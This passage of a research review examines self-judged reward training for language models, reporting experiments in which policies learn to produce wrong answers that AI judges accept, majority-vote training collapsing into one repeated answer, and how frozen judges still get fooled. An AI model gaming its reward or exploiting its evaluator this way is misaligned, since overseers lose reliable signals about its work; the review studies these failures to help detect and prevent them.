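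A rough calculation shows why training on such a judge's verdicts could make its errors more frequent. Before training, only 28% of the answers that passed and 3% of those that failed were correct. If the answers to a question were independent, about 70% of the preference pairs, each made of one passed and one failed answer, would contain two wrong answers. Training on those pairs can only teach the policy which wrong answers the judge accepts.

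The true share is probably higher, because a policy that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. After training, 21% of the passing answers were correct, almost the same as the policy's overall accuracy, so a pass gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

### The upper limit on the gap

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. Then $f$ is 1, $n$ is 0, and the pass rate is 100%, so the gap equals the share of wrong answers:

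$$p - a \le 1 - a$$

Zhou uses accuracy before training to predict the largest possible gap between the self-judge's score and correctness. The table compares that limit with the gap after training in four settings, all with Qwen3 models.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
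| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not given |

The two models with suppressed reasoning came within six points of the limit. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason step by step, the gap was only 8.6 points because the model gave few wrong answers, but its judge still accepted more than half of them. This result comes from a single run on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems.

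TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The negative gap there means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. By the formula, it must have rejected at least 4.6% of the correct answers.

Zhou describes the limit as a falsifiable bound, but no experiment could contradict it if accuracy is measured at the same time as the pass rate, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The version based on accuracy before training can be exceeded, because accuracy may fall during training. This happened in Wang's run with a Llama judge, described earlier. Accuracy began at 61%, so Zhou's method would predict a gap of at most 39 points. By the end, accuracy was 44% and the acceptance rate was 93%, a gap of 49 points.

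Zhou also proposes a risk score that a developer could calculate before training by multiplying the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. This is the first term of the gap formula, so it mostly measures how large the gap already is. Zhou's comparison of model sizes shows that the score predicts less well how much a judge will deteriorate. These results come from 128 test questions that were slightly easier than the full set.

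| Model size | Accuracy before | Wrong answers accepted before | Risk score | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 67.3% | 0.55 | 63.5 points |
| 4B | 30.5% | 65.2% | 0.45 | 60.9 points |
| 8B | 32.0% | 44.1% | 0.30 | 62.0 points |
| 14B | 42.2% | 60.8% | 0.35 | 53.1 points |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest risk score but ended with the second-largest gap. Its judge was initially the strictest of the four, yet it passed 95% of answers after training. A low false-positive rate on a policy's outputs before training is therefore weak protection.

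The risk score did better at predicting a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. When judging its own answers, that model initially accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, and its scores departed less from its accuracy.

### What caused the inflation?

In the frozen-judge test described earlier, the original 4-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. About 70% of the answers in that test were wrong, so this change alone would raise the pass rate by about 17 points. Drift in the judge isn't needed to explain the inflation, but the test can't rule it out.

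Zhou then replaced the judge's verdicts with an exact check against the answer key and kept the rest of the training the same. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge's pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. With the exact check, the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three. The judge's verdicts therefore caused the inflated scores, not DPO on the model's own answers alone.

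The same control makes the flat accuracy less striking, because even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only three points. The policy could improve little in this format with so few training questions. The judge's errors therefore account for only those three of the 80 points between the policy's accuracy and a perfect score.

More rounds of training made little difference. Over five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90%, and accuracy changed by an average of 2.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

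Score inflation was less consistent in Zhou's five runs with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. The table shows the results on 256 test questions.

| Run | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 81.3% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 86.3% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 81.6% | 24.2% | 25.4% |
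| 5 | 65.2% | 64.1% | 24.2% | 24.2% |

In three of the five runs, the pass rate rose sharply and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Neither figure rose in the other two runs. Since the model, data and method were the same, chance differences in the sampled answers or the training order seem to determine whether the policy finds errors that the judge reliably accepts. One run without inflated scores therefore does not show that the next run will be safe.

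Judges from other model families also accepted many of the answers that had fooled the Qwen judge, so some of the weaknesses the policy exploited were shared across models. Requiring the judge to solve the problem before using the policy's answer stopped nearly all false positives.

### Are stronger models at risk?

Current models can solve nearly all grade-school maths problems when they can reason, which leaves little room for a gap between self-judged score and correctness on GSM8K. Zhou's 94% is therefore not a good estimate of the gap a modern model would show there. Suppressing the policy's reasoning produced many wrong answers on an easy task, but a harder task could produce just as many without that restriction.

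Zhou tested this on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Qwen3 1.7B could reason at length before writing each program, and about 30% of its programs passed the hidden unit tests. When it judged its own programs, it accepted 45% of the wrong ones, giving a gap of 27.5 points before any training.

Zhou then had the policy write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let the judge choose one, instead of training the policy. With one program per problem, the gap was 20 points, under a slightly different way of counting invalid results. With 16, it was 59 points. The share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

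More candidates give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge accepted each wrong program independently with a probability of 45%, it would accept at least one of four wrong programs 91% of the time. In practice, mistakes on the same problem are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

The small gain in correct programs is more puzzling, because the judge accepted 88% of correct programs and only 45% of wrong ones. Perhaps few problems had both correct and wrong programs to choose between. Or the judge may have been better at separating easy problems from hard ones than at choosing among programs for the same problem. DPO and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so separating easy problems from hard ones doesn't help them.

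Zhou found a similar effect when Ministral 3 8B, a Mistral model, judged its own answers to 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths contest for secondary-school students. When the judge chose among 16 answers, the gap was 35 points. On 300 complete, readable answers, the gap was 14 points with a strict judging prompt and 29 with a lenient one. About a third of all the answers had no readable final result, but the gap remained positive even when Zhou counted every incomplete or unreadable answer as rejected.

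These tests show that a large gap between a self-judge's score and correctness can occur without suppressed reasoning. However, they involve small models choosing among answers, not a full training loop. Zhou's evidence that training itself inflates scores comes from grade-school maths.

A stronger model's greater accuracy lowers the limit on the gap between its self-judged score and correctness, but its remaining wrong answers may be harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the checks and judges that supply rewards. In one of the studies it describes, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

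Suppose the weak model is 40% accurate and the strong one 80% accurate, and ignore the correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between the judge's score and actual accuracy would be 0.6 × 32% = 19 points for the weak model and 0.2 × 83% = 17 points for the strong one. The strong model makes a third as many mistakes, but its gap is almost as large. These accuracies are invented, and the study did not involve training, so the example shows that this could happen but not how common it is.

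High overall accuracy can also hide a large gap between score and correctness on hard questions. Suppose a policy solves all 875 easy problems in a set of 1,000, but only 25 of the 125 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the self-judge's average score can exceed accuracy by at most 10 points. On the hard problems, accuracy is 20%, so the score can exceed it by as much as 80 points. Training could therefore reward many false answers to the questions on which the policy needs to improve.

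The limit is also hard to use where self-judging would be most valuable, because calculating it requires the policy's true accuracy, which a developer doesn't know without correct answers or some other independent check. Open-ended tasks may have no single correct answer. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use no judge for such tasks because they expect one to limit the policy's ability and invite reward hacking. They instead reward a model according to how much a hint it has generated changes its predicted response. Zhou thinks the maths results confirm the danger that motivated this design.

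### When self-judged training has worked

Zhou cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning on a model's own scores did improve its performance on Countdown puzzles and integrals without reference solutions. The researchers reported results comparable to those from formal checking. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored high enough to qualify for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest in solving integrals.

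In Countdown and integration, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A Countdown player might have to make 179 from the numbers 4, 7 and 25. Finding 25 × 7 + 4 takes some search, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition. Differentiating a proposed integral shows whether it is correct. For example, $x\sin x+\cos x$ is an integral of $x\cos x$ because its derivative is $x\cos x$. By contrast, checking the final answer to a grade-school word problem usually means working through the problem again.

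The formula with both error rates explains the difference between the two experiments better than Zhou's upper limit does. If a policy solved 20% of Countdown puzzles, the limit would be 80 points, as high as in the maths experiment. But if the judge checked the arithmetic and accepted only 2% of that policy's wrong answers, the gap would be at most 0.8 × 2% = 1.6 points.

An easy check protects the reward only if the judge carries it out properly. In the same 2025 work, small judges accepted wrong answers that used deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted these tricks. The researchers suggested that, at least in formal reasoning, judges may become reliable faster than policies learn to exploit them. Zhou's results give some reason for caution, because the judge's false-positive rate after training was about as high at 14 billion parameters as at 4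 billion. But those judges had to reply briefly, and none was as large as the leading models, so the suggestion remains untested at that scale.

An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the judge's scores were informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen some of the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A convincing test of self-judging would include random rewards as a control and more than one family of models.

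A model can generate its own rewards without writing a judgment. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* uses the model's confidence in its own output as the only reward, and reports that this matched GRPO with external rewards on maths benchmarks. Another common method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority answer.

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the majority answer is often wrong. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen because wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose ten samples are all wrong, two of them answer 12, and the other eight each give a different answer. Only the two that answer 12 receive a reward they don't deserve. A judge that rates all ten answers as plausible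 could reward all of them.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested voting on short factual questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer a question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In the voting version, the reward depended on the majority answer among the untrained model's samples. Because those samples predated training, the policy could not change the target.

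On new questions, models trained on their own votes scored within 0.2 points of models trained with the answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100. Both groups gained a little over three points on average, excluding runs in which the policy stopped answering altogether. Most of the gain came from better choices about when to abstain. The untrained models scored slightly higher than the trained ones when they sampled 32 answers per question and abstained where those answers disagreed most, so training had mainly taught the policy to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32.

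The same study suggests that exploitation doesn't always spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only three points. The policy had mostly memorized particular wrong answers that earned a reward.

Zhou's policy, by contrast, fooled the judge on questions it had never seen. This may be because its answers included working, and a persuasive way of presenting working can be reused on any question. A short fact, such as the name of a capital city, leaves less room for persuasion. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer carries over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

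A lenient judge still did harm in these experiments. At its normal setting, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, so the models learned to answer every question. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with this judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

### Why a judge with a large gap can still be useful

The size of the gap between a self-judge's score and correctness doesn't determine whether training will help, because DPO and GRPO learn from differences between answers. Two hypothetical judges of a policy that is 20% accurate illustrate this.

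| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 58% | 38 points |
| B | 50% | 60% | 58% | 38 points |

Training favours the answers that the judge scores higher on average, which are the correct ones for Judge A and the wrong ones for Judge B. The useful measure is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is 40 percentage points for A and −10 for B. This difference equals $1-f-n$, and Gupta and Joshi describe theoretical work in which it determines how fast the model learns when the judge's errors are random.

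For Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge, this difference fell from 31 points to 6 during training. Its verdicts therefore favoured correct answers at first, but its errors were systematic, so the policy could learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

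*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose scores were inflated but still useful for training. The judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. On a set of hard maths problems, those probabilities averaged 0.28 while the policy's accuracy was 0.17. The judge still ranked answers well, and would score a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time.

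After training, the policy was more accurate with one attempt per problem. With four attempts, it solved 85.0% of problems, compared with 85.2% before training, so it had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Average answer length barely changed, from 837 to 833 tokens.

An agent that judges itself accurately may still not improve. In *S3Gym*, agents scored their own actions, and those whose scores agreed more often with the environment's rewards did not improve more; the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.23. An agent also has to turn correct judgments into a better strategy, and some agents with fairly reliable scores failed to do so.

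## Does the loop collapse if it keeps running?

Researchers use *collapse* for three failures: the scores become too uniform to rank answers, the outputs lose variety, or accuracy falls. Each can happen without the others. The clearest case of falling accuracy comes from training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Loops that use a written judgment and DPO have mostly run for only two to five rounds, too few to show whether they eventually collapse.

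### When scores become too uniform

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its five-point scale often produced ties, and that answers scored closer to the maximum as meta-rewarding training went on, which made further improvement hard to detect. The judge also became more lenient, which pushed scores toward the maximum faster.

If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt, but it doesn't get worse. Near-ties are riskier because DPO and GRPO magnify small differences in score.

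The researchers didn't publish the number of usable pairs in each round, but the share of ties in one of their tests can be worked out. For the 170 fixed pairs of answers described earlier, they reported each judge's agreement with GPT-4 in two ways: $A$ counts each tie as half an agreement, and $B$ leaves ties out. If $t$ is the share of ties, then

$$A=(1-t)B+\tfrac{1}{2}t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{B-A}{B-\tfrac{1}{2}}$$

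Before the first round, $A$ was 51.48% and $B$ was 51.79%, so about 17% of pairs were ties.

| Implied share of ties | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With judge training | 17% | 10% | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Without judge training | 17% | 18% | 22% | 4% | 5% |

Ties became somewhat more common with judge training, but the judge could still rank more than three-quarters of the pairs. The test used only answers from the original model, so it doesn't measure any effect of the policy's newer answers scoring closer to 5. However, a training prompt yields no pair only if all seven of its answers tie, which is less likely than a tie between two. To reduce ties, the researchers suggest using a finer scale or comparing answers directly.

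### Why selection reduces variety

In the simplest self-training loop, a model writes two answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce it. The rejected answer is not used as a negative example.

Suppose 10% of the model's outputs share a flaw that the judge always prefers, and training reproduces the selected answers exactly. The judge picks an answer without the flaw only when both answers lack it. If $p_t$ is the share of flawed outputs after $t$ rounds, then

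$$p_{t+1}=1-(1-p_t)^2$$

At the start, the chance that both answers lack the flaw is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the flawed share rises to 19% after one round. Over the next four rounds it reaches 34%, 57%, 81% and 97%. The judge's scores rise in every round although its standards never change. One round of choosing the best of four answers has the same effect as two rounds of choosing the better of two, so the share would reach 81% after two rounds instead of four.

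A weaker preference only slows the process. If the judge prefers the flawed answer 73% of the time when it compares one with an answer that lacks the flaw, the share of flawed answers reaches 47% after five rounds and 92% after ten.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a general version of this loop. The model generates $K$ outputs, and one is selected with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the output's reward. The next model learns only from the selected outputs. The researchers prove that

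$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward of any output the initial model can produce. The average reward keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, and those differences shrink towards zero.

The proof assumes that the reward function never changes, that rewards have an upper limit, that the initial model sometimes produces outputs with rewards close to $r_*$, and that each new model fits the selected outputs perfectly. If the initial model also has some chance of reaching $r_*$ exactly, then by a second theorem the loop converges to the initial model's distribution restricted to its top-scoring outputs.

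Variety among those top-scoring outputs survives. If the initial model wrote two kinds of top-rated answer in a ratio of two to one, that ratio stays the same. A judge that gives full marks to many kinds of answer therefore removes less variety than one that gives full marks to only one kind.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran ten rounds with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. When they selected images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else. They then selected images that the classifier assigned to a class with high confidence, whichever class it was. This rule favoured no class explicitly, but the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven.

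When real images made up two-thirds of the training data in each round, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose. In the worked example with two answers, taking two-thirds of the data from the initial model would hold the flawed share at about 17%. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not counteract a deliberately corrupted selection process.

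If the judge changes during training, the reward changes too, which violates the theory's assumption of a fixed reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that change along with the model, and lists drifting preferences and lost diversity as risks. But those preferences belong to human users, so the theory only partly fits a model that judges itself.

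### How DPO differs

In the loop with two answers, supervised training can at most double an output's probability in one round. DPO has no such ceiling, because it also makes the losing answer less likely. If the judge's preferences follow a reward $r$, the ideal result of DPO is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A 73% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the meta-rewarding experiments and Zhou's, the odds of a flawed output would grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Its share would rise from 10% to more than 99.9% in one round. Real training stops well short of this solution, so the learning rate and the number of steps matter as much as $\beta$.

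The ideal share also depends on the choice of reference model. With $\beta$ at 1, it is 23% after one round. It stays at 23% if every round uses the initial model as its reference, but reaches 94% after five rounds if each round uses the latest model instead.

### Does losing variety make a model worse?

Concentrating on fewer answers can be useful. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this *sharpening*, where training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly. Sharpening adds no new information, but it can make good answers easier to obtain.

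Their theorems use the initial model's own log-probability as the reward, so the goal is its most probable answer, $y^*(x)$. The difficulty depends on how often the initial model already gives that answer, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most probable answer has a 1% chance on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. The researchers prove three main results:

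- **A lower limit.** In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Halving the share of prompts on which it may fail roughly quadruples that number.
- **Supervised training.** Training on the most probable of many samples comes close to this limit, provided the model can represent the distribution of selected answers.
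- **A variant of DPO.** This also works, but the most probable answer must beat every other by a clear margin. The proof also requires the model to be able to represent the ideal solution, and limits how far candidate models can depart from the initial one.

The margin matters because DPO responds to the size of the reward difference. Suppose the two most probable answers have probabilities of 40% and 39%. Supervised selection picks the first whenever both appear, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal DPO solution makes the first only 1.3 times as probable as the second.

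None of these theorems says that the most probable answer is correct, and none covers a judge that scores answers with a rubric.

Selection can reduce variety even when the reward is accurate. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) used correct answers to select training examples for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared supervised training, DPO and a mixture of the two on tests of common sense, maths and programming. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds.

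Mistral 7B's answers became less varied under every method, whether they were correct or incorrect. Measured over 50 sampled answers to each problem, variety fell in wording, meaning and, for maths, equations. A loss of variety alone is therefore not evidence that a model is exploiting its judge.

The researchers also examined problems that later models solved and the first model had missed. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. Training had mostly made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce, as the idea of sharpening would predict.

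The narrower range of answers may hurt performance on unfamiliar problems. After training on grade-school maths, the models that used supervised training or the mixed method did worse on harder algebra. DPO improved overall accuracy on the algebra but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. The researchers suggest that lost variety may be responsible, but they didn't test this separately.

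### When accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result matched the most common result for that problem, and 0 otherwise.

At first this worked nearly as well as training with the correct answers. At its best, the policy was about twice as accurate as the original model on three held-out maths contests. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The policy had gone through only about half the problems by then. When the policy was trained with correct answers, its accuracy kept improving beyond that point.

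The policy's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, and its outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. The policy had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. If all 32 answers to a problem agree, they all earn full reward, right or wrong. Repeating one answer therefore earns as much as solving every problem correctly, and it is easier to learn.

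On an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy fell only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps. The researchers suspect that hard problems make the failure happen sooner.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows theoretically that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the answer the model initially favours converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. This explains why errors become fixed on individual problems. Whether the model also comes to repeat one answer across all problems depends on what it generalizes from one problem to the next.

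When Shafayat and colleagues trained a policy on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest, it soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a problem agreed, they received the same score and the policy had nothing more to learn from them, which seems to have prevented a loss of accuracy in this case.

Three changes helped on the DAPO problems:

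- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to choose a stopping point.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** Majority answers from the original model gave similar accuracy and much more stable training. Repeating one answer no longer pays, because it matches the stored answer on only a few problems.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third prevented the failure for three passes. This worked even when the researchers identified easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself. Three passes amount to about 1,090 steps, well beyond the point where accuracy had peaked on the full set.

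The damage doesn't always spread to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after majority-vote training had failed on maths, performance on programming and general knowledge was about the same as before. The model's reasoning was still largely orderly, and the failure was mostly in its final answers. Rewarding a model's confidence did more harm. It concentrated probability on a small set of tokens, and performance fell on the other tasks too.

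Later methods try to catch a wrong majority before it becomes fixed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes, and notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

Prevention may also be easier than recovery. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Without enough encouragement to explore, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. In one version of the experiment, a bonus large enough to prevent this in a model that still gave varied answers was too small to reverse it once it had happened. The task was very small, but the result suggests that developers should intervene before a failure occurs.

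Unlike a written judgment, majority voting rewards agreement directly. A self-judged loop would collapse in the same way only if one response could win high scores on every prompt. The model's accuracy can still fall in other ways, as it did for one of Wang's policies under a frozen judge.

### What a few rounds can't show

Most loops that use DPO or supervised training have been short, and their results differ.

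| Experiment | Reward | Rounds | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Self-judge | 2 | Win rate still rising |
| Chen and colleagues | Model's own probabilities | 3 | Win rate fell in the third round |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Self-judge | 4 | Win rate still rising |
| Zhou | Self-judge | 5 | Pass rate near 90%, accuracy flat |
| Wu, Li and Liu | Correct answers | About 5 | Gains levelled off or dipped |

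Rising win rates after two or four rounds don't show that a loop is stable. In the worked example with two answers, a flaw that starts in 1% of outputs reaches 15% after four rounds, 72% after seven and 92% after eight. An experiment that stopped at four could miss most of this increase, especially if the evaluator also favored the flawed answers.

The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how much training a policy received. Zhou's policy wrote 2,560 answers over five rounds, while the meta-rewarding policy wrote 140,000 over four. Shafayat and colleagues' policy wrote between 200,000 and 310,000 answers before its accuracy peaked, and its majority votes changed with the policy at every step. A DPO loop normally updates its judge only once per round, so even a loop that produces many answers gives the judge few chances to drift.

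## Does giving the judge separate weights prevent the hacking?

Separate weights alone don't prevent reward hacking. A frozen judge can't drift, but the policy can still exploit it. Wang tested 12 pairings of a policy with a frozen judge. No policy became detectably more accurate on new problems, and several became much less accurate.

### A live judge compared with a frozen copy

The most direct test is to train the same policy twice, once with a live judge and once with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Ye and colleagues did this in the medical conversation experiment described earlier, and the live judge gave the better result.

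That result may not carry over to other tasks. The judge's list of criteria for each conversation limits how far its standards can shift, and a reference-free judge of maths answers has no such list.

In a DPO loop, freezing the judge can matter only from the second round on, because in the first round the model judges all the answers before any weights change. Zhou found strongly inflated scores after a single round, and a frozen copy of the starting model would have chosen the same preference pairs for that round. With GRPO, a live judge changes after every step, so freezing has an effect almost immediately.

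Other experiments cover only one side of the comparison. Lee and colleagues used only a frozen copy, Yuan and colleagues used only a live judge, and Africa and Ting's experiment had no second judge.

### Twelve pairings with frozen judges

Wang's policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang trained each on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, then ran GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems.

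The judge saw the problem and one answer, and had to say whether the final result was correct, with a single "Yes" or "No" and no reasoning. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No":

$$r=\sigma(aG+b),\qquad G=\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

Wang chose the constants $a$ and $b$ for each judge using answers from before training. The reward is continuous, so the policy gets more reward for making "Yes" slightly more probable, even when the verdict stays the same.

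To measure how deeply a policy had fooled its judge, Wang compared the false-positive rate during training, $f$, with the rate at the start, $f_0$:

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, $h$ is 0.5, because the policy has raised the acceptance rate by 40 of the possible 80 percentage points. To measure these rates, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

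The table shows all 12 pairings. Accuracy began at 33% for the smaller policy and 61% for the larger one. The judge's skill, measured before training, is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's skill | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | $h$ |
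|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
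| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% to 99% | 43% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 69% to 90% | 59% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 66% to 78% | 61% | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 65% to 93% | 44% | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | not recorded | 47% | 0.98 |

The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in any pairing was 3.7 percentage points. With 200 test problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the gain, although small real gains remain possible.

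Accuracy fell too far for separate weights to have prevented the hacking. With OLMo-2 1B, the smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer, leaving a gap of 98 points between the acceptance rate and accuracy.

The smaller policy's flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge isn't evidence against that judge, because rewarding correct answers produced no detectable gain either. But the policy ended at 32% with correct-answer rewards, so the training method alone doesn't explain a fall to 2%. Wang's runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have made such falls more likely.

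The pairing closest to using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge is the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Both came from the same base model, but Alibaba had trained the judge to follow instructions. Keeping the judge's weights fixed gave little protection in this case. The policy learned to get nearly all its wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy fell by 18 points.

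The judges accepted fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28). In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still gave the answer a score of 0.82.

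A separate judge can also influence the policy's style. When Llama 3.2 3B was the judge, the policies often dropped the format they had learned for the final answer and wrote "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own outputs. Some policies also dropped the format under other judges, so the change may not reflect a preference for Llama's style.

### Is it the judge's skill or its lead over the policy?

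Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones were generally harder to fool. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's initial skill and $h$ was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval is probably too narrow, because several pairings share a policy or a judge.

Within each family, the policy also fooled the larger judge less deeply. But size does not predict this well across families. For the smaller policy, $h$ was 0.37 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.85 with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

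Another possibility is that the judge's lead over the policy matters more than its skill alone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Wang measured the lead by comparing the judge's skill, $A$, with the policy's accuracy before training, $q$:

$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{A}{1-A}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

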